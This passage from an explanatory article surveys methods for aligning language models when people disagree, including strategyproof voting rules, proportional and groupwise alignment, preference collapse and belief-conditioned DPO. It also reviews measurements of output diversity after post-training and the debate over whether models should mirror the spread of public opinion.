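These are worst cases over every possible population, and nobody has measured such losses in a deployed model. The exponential example also depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the reference policy itself generates the comparisons. In the bakery example people vote without error, so $\kappa$ is infinite and the bounds give no guarantee. Even so, the best average utility is only 1.16 times that of the Borda winner and 1.08 times that of the Nash mixture.

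### When misreporting pays

The discussion so far has assumed that annotators vote honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if annotators can never gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. Borda count is not strategyproof because a response's score depends on its results against every alternative. Annotators can hurt their favourite's main rival by voting against it in comparisons that don't involve their favourite.

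Group 1 prefers A, but B has the highest Borda count. Suppose a quarter of group 1, or 10% of the population, starts voting for C over B. B's Borda count falls from 55% to 50% and C's rises to 47.5%, so A wins with 52.5%. Group 1 now gets a response it values at 10 instead of 7. If the whole group did the same, C would win and group 1 would get its least favourite response. Annotators rarely know enough about other people's votes to judge this precisely, but they can guess which rival response is strong and vote against it.

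The same lie backfires under Nash learning, where it lowers A's probability from 50% to 37.5%. Those people can instead help A, their favourite, by voting for B over A. This shrinks A's margin over B from 30 points to 10. C's probability depends on that margin, so C loses most of its share and A's probability rises to 62.5%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of monotonicity, in which a response can gain from losing votes, among the weaknesses of maximal lotteries.

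They also measured how much a group could gain by misreporting, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the probability of the group's favourite film rose by 6.1 percentage points under RLHF's rule and 1.2 points under Nash learning.

### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues object more fundamentally to both rules. If support for one of two responses rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the policy goes from never writing it to always writing it. They propose population-proportional alignment, which requires the probability of each response to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best.

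Votes on pairs do not reveal those shares, but they do limit them. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed A's worst result. The method therefore takes the lowest vote share $u_i$ that each response gets against any alternative, and sets

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the bakery example, the worst results are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. They add up to 100%, so the policy matches the three groups exactly.

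In the earlier example of two calibrated ensembles, however, the worst results were 40%, 30% and 60%, which add up to 130%. The policy scales these down to total 100%, so it writes the responses 31%, 23% and 46% of the time. The true shares were 40%, 30% and 30% in one ensemble and 10%, 30% and 60% in the other. Both ensembles produce the same votes, so no policy chosen from the votes could match both sets of shares. This one guarantees every group at least $1/1.3$, or 77%, of its share in either case. Developers can calculate that guarantee from the votes, but it can be weak when there are many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairs can always guarantee more than $2/M$ of each group's share, where $M$ is the number of responses.

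The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with a share $w$ of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$, and the limit is often lower. Group 1 could not raise A above 40% however it voted. However, the method considers only first choices, so a response that everyone ranks second may get little probability. It also cannot always choose a response that beats every other. A setting lets developers move gradually from proportional output towards the response with the best worst result.

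Kim and colleagues compared the method with DPO by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. One dataset used simulated people's favourite colours, and two used GPT-4.1's judgments for groups that differed in expertise or in preferred style. The table shows the win rate against the original model and the smallest fraction of its fair share that any group received.

| Dataset | Proportional: win rate | Proportional: smallest fraction | DPO: win rate | DPO: smallest fraction |
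|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 9% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 14% | 77.0% | 13% |
| Style | 84.0% | 50% | 84.8% | 38% |

The style results are encouraging because representation improved while the win rate fell by less than one point. On expertise, there was hardly any difference. On colours, the trained policy's win rate fell by 24 points and one group still got less than a tenth of its share, so training fell far short of proportional output. GPT-4.1 also classified the responses by group in the expertise and style tests, which adds noise to the measured shares.

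### When the policy can see who is asking

All of these rules give everyone the same output distribution. If the model received each user's group as input, it could output A for group 1, B for group 2 and C for group 3. The average utility would then be 7.8, compared with 6.5 for the best single response.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. Developers first list groups that the model can recognise from account information. If no user belongs to more than one group, developers can solve a separate Nash problem for each group. But one user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 60, and training a separate policy for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies.

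Their algorithm keeps one policy per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each vote, it updates the policies and weights of all the groups the voter belongs to. Given enough votes, no fixed policy has much advantage over the resulting mixtures within any listed group. Each listed group therefore gets the same worst-case distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL constraint allows the policy to produce it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

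Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one error-free vote per person, then measured distortion on held-out people. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 16 personas and rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
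| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, Nash learning raised average utility across the population but left the worst-served group worse off than with no training. With noisier votes ($\kappa = 4$), the groupwise method's distortion for coffee was 1.09, far below the guaranteed limit of about 2.07. The researchers chose the groups after looking at a reserved part of the data, and both tests used a handful of fixed options rather than training a language model.

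## Making the model's outputs reflect the spread of preferences

As in the earlier bakery calculation, a reward model can capture a split vote exactly and still lead to a policy that hides it. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, a recommendation, to response B, a list of questions, and the reward model has learned this split. The distribution that matters here is the policy's own, meaning how often it writes each response. If $p$ is the share of people who prefer A, the optimal policy satisfies

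$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows how often the policy writes A if the reference policy is equally likely to write either response.

| Share preferring A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Setting the KL coefficient to 1 reproduces the vote only because the reference policy is equally likely to write A and B. If it wrote B nine times as often as A, the trained policy would write A just 14% of the time, even though most people prefer it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this problem, where the minority's preference has almost no effect on the policy's outputs, preference collapse. They attribute it to a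 lopsided reference policy. Halpern and colleagues, in their survey, also use the term for the narrowing of outputs that comes from optimising hard against the reward.

Reference policies are often lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, the reference policy usually gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect length is partly responsible. Each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, so a long response is usually far less probable than a short one.

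### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues look for a penalty that removes this bias. They want the policy to write each response with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so that the relative probability of any two responses equals the vote that Bradley-Terry predicts. Suppose training maximises the average of $r(x,y) + R(\pi(y \mid x))$, where $R$ is the unknown penalty. At the optimum, $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for every response. Matching also requires $r = \log \pi + \text{constant}$. Together these give

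$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}$$

The solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Preference matching therefore maximises score plus entropy, with the entropy weighted by exactly 1. Ordinary RLHF would do the same with a KL coefficient of 1 and a reference policy that gave every possible text the same probability.

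That comparison also explains why the method fails on real text. A language model chooses each token from tens of thousands, and nearly all the resulting strings are gibberish, so rewarding the policy for spreading its probability encourages gibberish. With OPT-1.3B, a small language model, perplexity rose from about 7 under ordinary RLHF to 2,344. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step.)

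Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold, and keep the usual KL penalty elsewhere. In theory, the policy then matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. To test this, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 with OPT-1.3B.

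The match was still far from exact, and the method had drawbacks. With Llama-2-7B, average response length rose from 108 to 254, close to the longest average in the experiments (256), and perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6. The reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is meant to encourage variety. The training target also came from the reward model rather than from people's votes, so any error in the reward model would carry over.

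A deeper difficulty is that exact matching gives an opinion more of the output when there are more ways to express it, because the policy assigns probabilities to texts rather than to the opinions people hold. Suppose there is one good way to write the recommendation and three equally good ways to write the list of questions, and people prefer the recommendation to any of the lists by 60 to 40. Exact matching gives the four texts weights of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so the policy writes a list of questions two thirds of the time.

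### Choosing an opinion before writing

One way round this is to have the model pick an opinion first and then write a response that expresses it. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, do this with Group Distributional Preference Optimization. They call the opinion a belief, $b$, and split the policy into two steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} \pi(b \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, b)$$

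Each belief, such as "very bad", has its own token, and the model writes one of these tokens before its answer. One part of the loss moves the tokens' probabilities towards the shares of the group that hold each belief. The other part is a DPO loss that, given a belief, favours a response expressing it over one expressing a different belief. Because each comparison is conditioned on a belief, people with opposite views no longer push the same probabilities in opposite directions.

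Yao and colleagues tested the method on survey questions about global issues, using answers from the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each survey answer. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between the beliefs of Pythia-2.8B after training and the country's survey results, where 0 means identical.

| Country | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Group method |
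|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The smaller GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern. Applying DPO to the fine-tuned model made the match much worse, which Yao and colleagues attribute to conflicting preferences cancelling each other out.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests another explanation. They drew the preferred belief in each pair in proportion to its popularity and the rejected one at random. If every other belief was equally likely to be the rejected one, a belief with share $s$ beats one with share $t$ in a fraction $s/(s+t)$ of their comparisons. This fits Bradley-Terry exactly, with scores of $\log s$ and $\log t$. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference policy's probability for each belief by $s^{1/\beta}$, but the fine-tuned reference policy already produces beliefs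 in roughly the right shares, so popularity is counted twice. In one example, 56% of respondents thought the European Union was doing a "somewhat good job" on climate change. Even with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 1, squaring the shares and renormalising would raise that answer to 81% of the output.

The comparison with DPO favours the group method, which trains directly on the shares used to evaluate it. Fine-tuning on examples is a stronger baseline, and the group method beat it in all six cases. Most of that gain came from the part of the loss that fits the shares. However, a model can pick beliefs in the right proportions and then write answers that don't express them. GPT-4o classified only 47% to 63% of the group method's answers as containing the belief the model had just chosen, compared with 36% to 47% for DPO.

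Yao and colleagues also cite, as evidence that the model represents minorities, an answer in which it calls the EU's climate policy a "very bad job", a view held by 8% of respondents. But a single answer can't show this, since a model that always gave that answer would also have produced it.

In a second experiment, a model trained on real Amazon reviews predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for one of 692 films and then wrote a matching review. The group method again came closest to the actual ratings and produced the most consistent reviews. Ratings and survey answers can be used directly as beliefs, but most preference datasets don't include beliefs. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them from the text. Their method also needs a separate model for each group.

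### Three ways to serve a divided public

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to deal with disagreement, one of which is to match the model's output to a population's opinions.

An *Overton pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If asked about the bakery, the model might explain the case for opening it, list the questions to settle first, and say that people disagree about which matters more. The risk is false balance, where a fringe view appears to have as much support as a common one. Stating how much support each view has would help, but Sorensen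 and colleagues note that language models are bad at this. Overton pluralism also needs long answers, so it doesn't suit someone who wants a yes or a no. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such answers, whereas an earlier system combined several community-specific models and used another model to summarise their answers.

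A *steerable* model adopts a perspective that the user or developer chooses. Someone who asks for blunt advice gets the recommendation, and someone who asks for help thinking it through gets the questions. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow. If they define a perspective too broadly, such as "answer like a Protestant", the model may produce a stereotype.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Preference matching and the group method both aim for this. Such a model suits researchers who want to try out a survey on simulated respondents, for example. Developers must choose the population, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

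A set of reward functions can support all three if developers train a separate policy on each function. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing the user an answer from every policy (or combining the answers into one statement), choosing the policy that best fits the user's stated preference, or picking a policy at random according to its weight. With random selection, the weights rather than the KL coefficient control how often each kind of answer appears. The mixture therefore preserves the disagreement even if a small coefficient makes each policy give its highest-reward kind of answer almost every time.

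The mixture is only as accurate as its weights. In the earlier example of two ensembles that fit the same votes, random selection would give the recommendation 40% of the time with one ensemble and 10% with the other. Running several policies also takes more computing resources than running one, which is a reason to keep the set small.

### How training changes the variety of answers

The formulas above describe ideal optima, but Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured real models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage for two 7-billion-parameter versions, as a percentage of the variety in the base model's answers.

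| Training stage | Version that reasons first | Version that answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss came before preference training began. Karouzos and colleagues link it to narrow training data, because the reasoning version learned from answers written by only two other models. Preference collapse therefore explains at most part of the loss. Models also wrote or judged many of the responses in the DPO data, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of disagreement between human annotators.

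Less variety isn't always worse, since some of the missing answers were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the drop remained on mathematics problems, and less than 10% remained on one set of programming problems. Stories became more alike, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The drop is more worrying on prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial subjects. The reasoning version lost 78% of its variety on these prompts, though the measurement doesn't show which viewpoints disappeared.

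Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore variety through changes at the time of use alone. Their main test was to turn off the model's reasoning, which didn't bring the variety back. However, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured variety. Their paper responds to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer and colleagues object that comparing answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts is too weak a baseline, because any two answers to one question will have something in common. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

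Prompting may increase variety without fully restoring it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Instruction-tuned models wrote a much narrower range of stories than base models, even when the prompt asked for several different ones, and larger models generally did worse.

A model could also give varied answers in the wrong proportions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared models with a 2019 Pew survey of Americans on 59 economic questions. They had each model answer repeatedly as a survey participant and counted its answers. Separately, they asked it what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average error, measured as the share of probability that would have to move between options to match the survey.

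| Model | Base, answering | After training, answering | Base, stating percentages | After training, stating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Giving every option the same probability would produce an error of 27.1%. The base models' answers were barely better than that, and the trained models' were much worse. The base models did better on a second measure, which treats near misses on an ordered scale as smaller errors, but the trained models did not. Trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while base models reduced them to about 70% of their true size.

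Two of the three trained models were better than their base versions at stating the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, had an error of 14.2%. A model can therefore describe a split in opinion that its own answers don't reproduce. A developer who wants proportional answers could ask the model for the percentages, pick an option at random in those proportions, and ask for a response that expresses that option. This would resemble the group method without the extra training, and the developer would likewise need to check that the response fits the chosen opinion.

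Training sometimes improves the match with surveys. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, at different stages of training by asking it to state percentages. Later stages matched the World Values Survey better but two other surveys worse. Calibrating the stated percentages made the results much more consistent.

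Earlier work suggested that some of the lost variety moves into the individual answers. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to versions of Llama 2, five times each. The base model usually took one side, while the chat version presented both more often and more consistently. The chat version's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and covered most of the useful information in the base model's answers. Its repeated answers were more alike partly because each one contained more. Measurements that only compare answers with each other would show this as a loss of variety.

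### Should a model mirror the public?

A user normally receives one answer, not the distribution. When a majority prefers one kind of answer, a model that matches the spread of preferences satisfies fewer users than one that always follows the majority. For example, 60% of users might want a recommendation and 40% a question. If the model can't tell which users want which, always giving a recommendation satisfies 60% of them. Giving recommendations 60% of the time and questions 40% of the time satisfies only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$, or 52%. With a 90/10 split, the figures are 90% and 82%.

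Sorensen and colleagues say the random variation that comes from sampling answers is undesirable where developers need tight control, such as in customer support. For personal advice, presenting the range of views or letting the user choose avoids the problem. The argument for mirroring the spread of preferences is stronger when people use many answers together, as in simulated surveys or a large collection of stories. It also has some force for a chatbot with millions of users, because a model that always took the majority's side on a contested question would push all of them toward that view. People in the minority would also never get the answer they prefer.

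Critics also point out that popularity doesn't make a claim true. If 30% of people believe a medical myth, a model that mirrored them would repeat it to 30% of those who asked. Supporters of pluralism mostly agree. Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers from reasonable ones, and Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. But preference collapse doesn't prevent false answers either. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception.

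Safety limits are a harder case for mirroring, because a limit works only if the model applies it every time. Otherwise, a user can repeat a request until the model complies. Suppose 5% of people think a model should explain how to make a dangerous weapon, and the model complies 5% of the time. Someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the instructions.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributionally pluralistic model will often express a harmful view if the view is common. They suggest first restricting the model to reasonable answers, but somebody then has to decide which answers are reasonable, and public opinion alone can't settle that. Halpern and colleagues propose removing the reward functions that disagree most with the population. This filters out unusual views rather than harmful ones, so it could remove a harmless view and keep a widespread prejudice.

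Opinions also change. Freedman imagines that researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956 and given it the values of the time. Widespread use of that system today would hold back moral change. The same objection applies to any model with fixed values, including one that accurately reflects how people disagreed when its developers collected the data. Freedman instead proposes a jury of personal reward models that developers regularly update with new participants. The jury ranks several possible answers, and a published voting rule picks the winner. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting, in which adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result. The user still gets one answer, but anyone can check how the jury chose it and argue for a different rule.

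Much of this dispute arises because critics of mirroring tend to think of drug doses, weapons and individual requests for advice, while its supporters think of surveys, fiction and contested moral or political issues. Many real prompts combine both kinds of question. Someone who asks whether a school should require vaccination needs an accurate account of the vaccine's risks, and that account shouldn't vary with public opinion. But whether those risks justify a requirement is partly a question of values, on which a model could reasonably present several views.
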